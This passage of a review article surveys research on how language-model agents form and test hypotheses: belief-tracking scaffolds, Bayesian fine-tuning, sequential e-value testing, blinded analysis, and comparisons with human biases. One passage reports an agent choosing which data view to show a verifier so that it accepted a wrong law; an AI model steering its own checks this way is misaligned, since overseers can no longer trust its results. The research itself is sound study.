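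When a prediction fails, the agent describes the pattern that the model missed and makes the smallest change to the model that would account for it. It then checks the revised model against all the earlier experiments and discards the revision if it contradicts any of their results.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines explicit probabilities with checks of this kind in a scaffold called Epistemic Compass. The hypotheses are executable, so the scaffold can replay each one on every past experiment and label the result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model reads these labels and divides probability among the hypotheses. It then uses the unresolved conflicts to propose four new candidates at a time and picks one. It must review the whole record before its answer becomes final.

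Both teams used simulated worlds with hidden laws. The table shows how often agents found the right answer, with the same model and experimental budget within each row.

| Scaffold | Task | Model | Ordinary agent | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSCM | Invented physics, first attempt | GPT-5.5 | 7% | 56% |
| EvoSCM | Complete gene networks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 77% |
| Epistemic Compass | Altered physical laws | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38% | 53% |
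| Epistemic Compass | Altered physical laws | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 67% | 72% |
| Epistemic Compass | Enzyme reactions | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64% | 79% |
| Epistemic Compass | Enzyme reactions | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88% | 90% |

EvoSCM's agent evidently needed hypotheses that made definite predictions, and experiments that could tell them apart. The full system scored 75 per cent for its explanations of the invented physics. When Zhao and colleagues kept the rest of the system but let the agent state its hypotheses in ordinary text, the score fell to 48 per cent, below the ordinary agent's 52, so writing beliefs down does not explain EvoSCM's gains. The score fell to 47 per cent when the agent chose experiments at random, and to 63 per cent when it kept one causal model instead of six.

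In Epistemic Compass, tracking beliefs helped more on some tasks than on others. Removing the belief updates lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 79 to 68 per cent on enzymes, but only from 61 to 58 per cent on physical laws. Yu and colleagues also classified the errors in 243 runs on the physical laws. The ordinary agent recognised conflicting evidence but failed to revise its belief in 15.7 per cent of runs, compared with 9.5 per cent with the scaffold. The scaffold therefore modestly changed the agent's judgement as well as what it recorded.

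These gains don't necessarily contradict Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that the choice of scaffold made little difference, because neither of the two simple scaffolds they compared held the agent to a prediction. Their broader point that the underlying model matters still holds. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its explanation score on the invented physics from 31 to 49 per cent with causal models it had developed itself, and to 74 per cent with causal models developed by GPT-5.6 Sol. A good record can therefore help a weaker model, but the best record came from a stronger model.

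Neither study used real experiments, where measurements are noisy and the true explanation may not fit into a few equations.

### Learning from educated guesses

Training can change how a model weighs evidence even without a scaffold. Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 on what turned out to be true. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule.

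In each of five rounds, the model was given three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommended one to a simulated user, and was then told which one the user preferred. There were 624 kinds of user, each with fixed preferences. The Bayesian program started by assigning every kind the same probability and updated these probabilities after each choice. Its accuracy on new flights rose from 58 per cent after one round to 81 per cent after five. The small models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without further training, stayed close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

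Qiu and colleagues trained each of them in two ways. In "oracle teaching", the model imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user would choose. In "Bayesian teaching", it imitated the program, including its early mistakes. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, both on flights and on two tasks the models were not trained on.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
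|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Oracle | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Oracle | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian | 68% | 59% | 69% |

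The program makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than the oracle, which is always right. The program's guess depends only on the evidence so far, and a model can learn that relationship. In the first round nobody can know what the user wants, so the oracle's answer depends on information that the model doesn't have.

The hotel task closely resembles the flight task. Web shopping is a harder test of transfer because it uses descriptions of real products, and nobody can easily list every preference a shopper might have. Bayesian teaching kept its lead there, though over a smaller range. The trained models also improved from round to round with 500 human users. The untrained models started well with these users, probably because most people want cheap flights, but the models learned nothing from further choices.

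A model could imitate the program's recommendations without forming anything like the program's estimate of the user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) therefore examines the internal activity of Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma. The researchers trained probes to extract each model's estimate of the user's preferences, then gave that estimate to a program that picks the flight that best fits those preferences.

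For the model with Bayesian training, the program agreed with the ideal recommendation 86 per cent of the time, and the model itself 84 per cent. The model therefore made nearly the best possible use of its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mostly from inaccuracies in those beliefs. For the model with oracle training, the figures were 78 and 69 per cent, so it held useful information that it did not use in its recommendations. A probe can miss part of what a model represents, so the 86 per cent is only an estimate of the best the model could do with its beliefs.

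Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the belief inside each model and checked whether its recommendations changed when, and only when, they should. The model with Bayesian training scored 77 per cent and the other scored 52 per cent, where chance is about 50. The Bayesian-trained model's beliefs therefore affected its choices, so the training changed the judgement itself.

Qiu and colleagues' training taught models to combine evidence whose meaning is simple, such as a user's choice of the cheaper flight, which probably means the user cares about price. It did not teach them to judge how much a result in skin cells reveals about stomach cells. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models or reasoning models would benefit. Newer models may need this training less, since Filbry and colleagues' models already did such calculations with almost no error when they could write out their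 reasoning or run code.

### Adding up evidence at a fixed error rate

A third approach keeps the model unchanged and restricts how its tests can count as evidence. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, POPPER. Given a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a design agent looks for something measurable that should not occur if the gene has no such effect. An execution agent runs the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.

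An agent that keeps testing a false hypothesis until a test supports it will often find support by chance. If it runs up to five independent tests and accepts any p-value below 0.1, this will happen 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent of the time. POPPER limits this risk by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It then multiplies the e-values and declares the hypothesis supported if the product reaches 10. When there is no effect, the chance of the product ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten, however many tests the agent runs and whenever it stops.

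The ZAP70 example uses the formula e = 0.5 ÷ √p.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity correlate with that of the pathway's genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter the gene's activity also alter the pathway's? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
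| Are rare variants of the gene associated with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues don't list an e-value for the third test, but their final product implies that it counted as 0.5, the e-value for a p-value of 1. Unsuccessful tests therefore lower the product, and an agent can't raise it by leaving them out.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER wrongly found support in 8 to 10 per cent of cases where the researchers had shuffled the data, close to its 10 per cent limit for such errors. It found support for 58 to 64 per cent of true hypotheses, compared with 1 to 38 per cent for an ordinary agent. Nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER on one set of hypotheses but took nearly ten times as long.

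The guarantee holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are valid, and both depend on a language model. The arithmetic prevents an agent from gaining by stopping when the results look favourable, but it can't correct a bad analysis. False support on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose to 34 per cent when the researchers removed a step that checks relevance, and to 78 per cent when they kept the step but used Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their analysis of failures, misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause, at 36 per cent.

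POPPER tries to refute the claim of no effect, not the hypothesis itself. If every test fails to refute that claim, it reports the hypothesis as unvalidated, never as false. When Yu and colleagues adapted POPPER as a pre-submission check for their enzyme task, it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 64 to 75 per cent but lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 88 to 70 per cent.

### Separate roles and hidden names

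POPPER's design agent is given the names and descriptions of the datasets but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on whether the result looks favourable. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to searches that cover many hypotheses. Its agents look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens.

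Between 40 and 95 per cent of the patterns reported by existing search methods were false. Filtering them with e-values reduced this to around the 10 per cent target, but lost an average of 36 per cent of the true discoveries. The researchers' method, DISCO, found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee. The part of DISCO that chooses what to test next receives only a broad band for the strength of each hypothesis's evidence, not the outputs themselves. Partly because of this restriction, DISCO can base its final standard of proof on the number of hypotheses it tested rather than on a maximum fixed in advance.

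Having a separate system give the verdict is not enough if the agent still controls what that system sees. In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026), an agent chose which view of simulated data to show a fixed equation verifier. This choice alone could change the verdict, and on one benchmark it led the verifier to accept a wrong law. Requiring four prescribed views to agree removed almost all the errors, but on that benchmark, always using one fine-grained view gave the right answer every time.

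Separate agents may also miss the same errors. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) points out that models reviewing their own work often confirm its mistakes, and that most debating systems run all their agents on one underlying model. POPPER's agents also share one model. Huang and colleagues' main comparisons changed the statistics, the relevance check and the way the agent wrote code, but kept design and execution separate, so they don't show how much that separation contributed.

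Blind analysis withholds some information from the analyst. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) had Claude rank the 20 most promising drug targets among 100 genes for each of four cancers, once with the genes' names and once with codes in their place. For a type of colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked first with its name and fifth without it. The model justified the higher rank by citing existing drugs, which the data did not mention. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the little-known gene DPP8 had the strongest signal on one set of measures, but it ranked third when the names were hidden and ninth when they were shown.

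On average, 16 per cent of the top 20 changed, while both versions included the same number of established targets. Each version ran only once per cancer, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes. Cuccarese claims that the comparison reveals the influence of memory, but not that the blind ranking is better, since it may be useful to know that a gene already has a drug. Hiding names did improve the judgement of Zhang and Li's agents, but their questions were about what the data supported. Codes also don't always hide a gene's identity, since a mutation rate of 42 per cent in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS.

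Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, is harder to enforce. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can try an analysis on a released model before registering it. It proposes registering analyses for a model that doesn't exist yet. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends preregistration to people who run experiments on agents. Neither paper tests agents that register their own plans. EvoSCM's agent does something similar when it records its predictions before each experiment, but Zhao and colleagues' comparisons don't include a version without that step, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from it.

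## Do findings about people carry over to machines?

Researchers took many of the tests in this field, and some of the remedies, from psychology. Applying them to models assumes that a model can take the same test as a person, makes the same pattern of errors, and makes them for the same reasons. The last assumption matters most for remedies, because a remedy aimed at a human cause may do nothing for a model that makes the same error for another reason.

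### Giving a model the same test

No published study appears to have given language models Kuhn's tasks, in which a scene contains both a good explanation (the runner's shoes) and the evidence (the trophy). The closest study is probably *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which examines how confident models are in an answer after reading different kinds of support for it. In one condition, the supporting text belongs to a different question. In another, the text gives the right answer but bases it on a guess, a vague memory or, in mathematics problems, faulty working. This tests whether a model can tell good support from bad. The children Kuhn tested had a different difficulty, because fast shoes are relevant to a race and do help to explain the win.

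When researchers give models a test designed for people, they usually change it. In the original blicket experiment, people saw four objects, two of which were blickets, and only had to say which two. Jhaveri and colleagues used more objects, added a third kind of rule, required the model to state the rule and fixed the game at 45 turns. These changes made the task harder, but they also mean the models' scores can't be compared with those of the original participants.

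Models' training data probably also includes descriptions of the classic experiments, which is partly why Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced Wason's numbers with words. This exposure could help a model avoid the mistake participants typically make, or lead it to repeat that mistake. Giving the same model the classic wording and a disguised version of the same problem would show how much the exposure matters, but no one seems to have made that comparison yet.

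### Whether a stated probability is a belief

Suppose one person has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If every bias was equally likely at the start, both should give heads a probability of 0.5. Then they both see 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads. The first person should move to 14/20, or 0.70, and the second only to 33/58, or 0.57, because the second had more evidence behind the same initial probability.

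Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call that amount the weight of a belief. They count it in observations, so it is not the same as the weight of evidence in decibans. To measure it, they give a model some tosses, add new ones, and compare how strongly its answer depends on the proportion of heads in each set:

weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old tosses ÷ effect of the new tosses)

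For an ideal reasoner, 64 tosses already seen count as much as 64 new ones, whether they came as a list or as a summary of the counts. Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters and found that the 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when given as a list, and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers told a model the coin's rate directly, new tosses did not change its answer to one question, but under another question with the same correct answer, the stated rate counted as much as 54 tosses.

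Li and colleagues conclude that these models store an answer without the evidence for it, and recalculate their confidence in it each time from the text they reread. Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave the 64 tosses about the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form.

People have a related weakness. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that confidence depends more on how extreme the evidence looks than on how much of it there is. The results mean that a single probability from a model is a poor guide to the probability it will give after the next piece of evidence. Studies that measure the probability before and after each piece of evidence, as Igoe and colleagues did, are more reliable.

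### Can models tell belief from knowledge?

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark called KaBLE to test whether language models can distinguish what a person believes from what is true. One of its tasks has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the later published version, which covers 24 models. Models released since May 2024 were about 91 per cent accurate at judging whether claims were true, but they were 34 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent. This is a reason to doubt the summary's title, because acknowledging Mary's false belief requires the same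 distinction as acknowledging the user's.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a simpler explanation. They gave ten open models the same task with 18 different expressions in place of "I believe". With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims. In 43 per cent of the written reasoning they sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true, although the task didn't ask for this. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest.

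The table shows how accuracy on false claims changed when the researchers added an instruction about fact-checking.

| Expression | No instruction | Told to fact-check | Told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

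The right answer is always yes, so an instruction that only made models say yes more often would also have raised these scores. Nguyen and Salim ruled out that explanation for a different intervention on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They made its calculations draw less on the words of the claim while it answered. Its rate of correctly acknowledging beliefs rose from 74 to 82 per cent, and its accuracy at judging the same claims fell by only one point.

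Kuhn's four-year-olds may also have misunderstood the question, but asking it more clearly hardly helped them. The models improved a great deal with one added instruction, so their errors probably came more from misreading the task than from missing the distinction. KaBLE also concerns belief and fact rather than hypothesis and evidence, so a perfect score would not show that a model keeps its own hypothesis separate from the evidence.

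### People and models looking for the same rule

The best direct comparisons use Zendo, a game in which the player arranges coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule, such as "most of the blocks are red". In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) let the player run seven experiments and then judge eight new arrangements, half of which fitted the rule. People had averaged 5.26 correct answers in an earlier study. A language model playing by itself averaged 4.60, and guessing would average 4.

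The researchers also looked at which rules and arrangements were hard. The language model's accuracy explained only 25 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy. They then used a language model only to propose rules, and a separate program weighed the proposals by Bayes' rule. When the program assumed strict rules, it scored 6.55, better than people, but explained 10 per cent of the variation. When it also allowed rules that hold most of the time, its score fell to 5.35, but it matched people more closely, explaining 57 per cent of the variation.

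*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) had 19 people and several agents play games using pictures of three-dimensional scenes. People succeeded in 73 per cent of their attempts at six games, while an agent running GPT-5 mini succeeded in 40 per cent. Part of the gap comes from vision. Over a larger set of 22 games, the agent's success rate rose from 44.5 to 57.6 per cent when it received written descriptions instead of pictures. With pictures, the agent's success rate was 45.5 per cent when it ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.2 per cent when it ran Claude Opus 4.8.

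After proposing a nearly correct rule and seeing a counterexample, both people and agents often changed the rule too much. In a game whose rule was "at least three red objects and exactly one pyramid", a person and the agent were each close to the rule by the seventh guess, but their later guesses were further from it.

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) modelled another human error, which depends on the order of the evidence. People who see 30, 31 and 33 as examples of a category tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and keep to it after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and disregard 31. People cling harder to the early idea when they also have to memorise other numbers. The researchers reproduced this effect by letting their program consider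 fewer hypotheses at once. Across their experiments, language models alone did not reproduce the human patterns, though they deliberately left out reasoning models.

### Opinions before and after a briefing

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) compared changes in voters' opinions with changes in models' answers. At America in One Room in 2019, 526 American voters answered a survey before and after balanced policy briefings and organised discussion. Wali and Tayyab gave models the participants' demographic details, told them to answer as those people, and gave them the same briefings. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, across five questions about supporters of the other party. A positive number means more hostility.

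| Who answered | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Three of the models changed in the same direction as people but five to seven times as much. GPT-5.1 changed in the opposite direction, whether it was playing Democrats, Republicans or independents.

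Much of this change was not a response to the arguments. When the researchers replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, which is more than half of Gemini's change after the real briefing. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the political briefings left hostility about 0.6 points lower in Gemini and 1.25 points higher in GPT-5.1. The comparison with people is also not exact, because the people had met and talked, while the models only read the briefings.

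### Where the patterns match

The next table sets these results beside earlier ones. Only its last two rows compare people and models on the same material.

| Situation | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests in games like Wason's | Mostly test cases that fit their guess | Mostly do the same, but GPT-5.2-Chat mostly tested cases that did not fit |
| Updating on a result | Moved too little in the experiments with poker chips | Moved too far on real biology, and too little in some artificial tasks |
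| Meeting disagreement | Judge opposing arguments weaker and try to refute them | Gave opposing advice over twice its proper weight when they could not see their own answer |
| Seeing a counterexample in Zendo | Often overcorrect | Often overcorrect |
| Reading a political briefing | Became slightly less hostile | Became much less hostile, more hostile, or hardly changed |

People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to disagreement. Psychologists worry mainly about people who won't change their minds, whereas Kumaran and colleagues' models changed their answers too easily. But the people in Edwards and Smith's experiment were defending opinions they cared about, while the models were answering questions about the latitudes of towns. People might also defer to an adviser about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. Giving people the same questions and advice as the models would remove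 the difference in subject matter.

### What causes the errors in people

Kuhn's explanation is that people are only weakly aware that their theories are theories, so they can't compare them with the evidence. Some developmental research supports this. *The Emergence and Development of Scientific Thinking During the Early Years* (Osterhaus, Brandone and colleagues, 2021) reviews a two-year study of seven- and eight-year-olds. Children who better understood that minds interpret the world were also more likely to apply that idea to science. These are correlations, so a general improvement in thinking could explain both.

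This explanation does not transfer easily to models. In Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, the model had to write down its hypothesis in every round, which made the hypothesis an explicit object, at least on the page. It still proposed mostly triples that fitted the hypothesis. Limited memory is not an obvious explanation either, because a model usually has all the earlier evidence in its input. However, Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama made less use of evidence from the middle of a game, so a model can underuse evidence that is still in its input.

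Motive is the other common explanation. Someone who gets a worrying test result, for example, wants it to be wrong. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models. In one of the original experiments, researchers told some participants they would have to justify their party affiliation, which pushed their opinions towards their party's. Others had to justify their opinions on the policy, to encourage accuracy.

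None of the models' average responses correlated strongly with people's across the conditions. The highest correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the model and people ranked the conditions in the same order. In one of the four experiments, the researchers gave some models demographic profiles, but this did not make their responses match people's. The researchers note that earlier studies with personas had reported something closer to motivated reasoning, so the question is still open. Several models refused to answer so often that only three gave enough responses for all four experiments.

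A model without a persona has no party to defend, so it is not surprising that a reminder of party loyalty affects it differently than it affects people. The result is evidence against party loyalty as a motive in models, but it does not show that they weigh arguments fairly. In the two experiments that asked for ratings of the arguments, people's opinions correlated with their own ratings at 0.79 and 0.90, and the correlation was lower for every model with enough responses.

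### Where models might get their biases

Language models learn from text written by people, so they could pick up human biases during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, the later stage, which uses examples of instructions and answers. They trained two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and scored every model on 32 biases.

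The models' scores grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data. On a measure where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, the figures were 0.10 for pretrained model and 0.03 for instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but the grouping is weak, and the two original models differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text. Fine-tuning also had a large effect on some biases. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which comes close to confusing a hypothesis with the evidence for it. On one measure, where 0 means no bias, both models scored close to 0 before fine-tuning. Afterwards T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. The retrained versions mostly kept the direction of their own pretrained model,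 whichever instructions they had learned from, so pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias even though it hardly showed until fine-tuning.

Training to please users is another possible cause. Developers use people's ratings to train models, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Itzhak and colleagues' instruction data do not test this, because they consist of example answers. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to testing it in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They gave 18 models false statements in 19 styles and checked whether the models accepted them. Models with instruction training accepted fewer than models with pretraining alone, and larger models accepted fewer than smaller ones. If later training mainly taught models to agree, the models with instruction training should have accepted more. But instruction training could make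 a model both better informed and more likely to agree with users.

The style of a statement also affected whether models accepted it. They accepted more statements phrased as commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and fewer phrased as reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes…"). Giving less weight to a reported belief is reasonable. Models were also especially persuaded by statements worded as if for a small child, which is harder to defend.

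Memorised knowledge has the best experimental support as a cause of ignoring data. Zhang and Li's agents followed reversed data far more often once the researchers hid the gene names. People have a version of this problem too, like the children who could not set aside what they knew about sunlight and plants. Memorised knowledge can't explain why models give in to an adviser, which is roughly the opposite failure, so these errors probably don't all have the same cause.

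### Should anyone call it confirmation bias?

The best argument for the term is that it describes behaviour. Psychologists have used it for decades without agreeing whether the behaviour comes from motive, memory or a sensible habit of positive testing, so it would be odd to require a known cause only for machines. The term has also been useful. Jhaveri and colleagues saw a human pattern, so they looked for a remedy in research on people, and it helped reasoning models.

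But researchers use "confirmation bias" for a low share of incompatible triples, for short reasoning that supports a first answer, and for a judge that defers to a false note from an expert. Someone who reads that a model "has confirmation bias" can't tell which of these it did, and may expect it to do the others. That expectation could be misleading. Gemma, for example, stuck to an answer it could see but overreacted to criticism when the answer was hidden, and no single human label predicts both.

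Psychological terms can also name an error after a guess about its cause. Wali and Tayyab call their models' errors "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model conforms to a stereotype of the person it is playing. But a stereotype of Republicans does not explain why an article about pasta made the simulated Republicans friendlier to Democrats.

On balance, the term is acceptable for a measured behaviour if the writer states the measure, but it is a poor guide to choosing a remedy. An agent that follows its memory instead of the data may need the names in the data hidden, while a judge that defers to a false expert already has the right evidence and needs a reason to trust that evidence.
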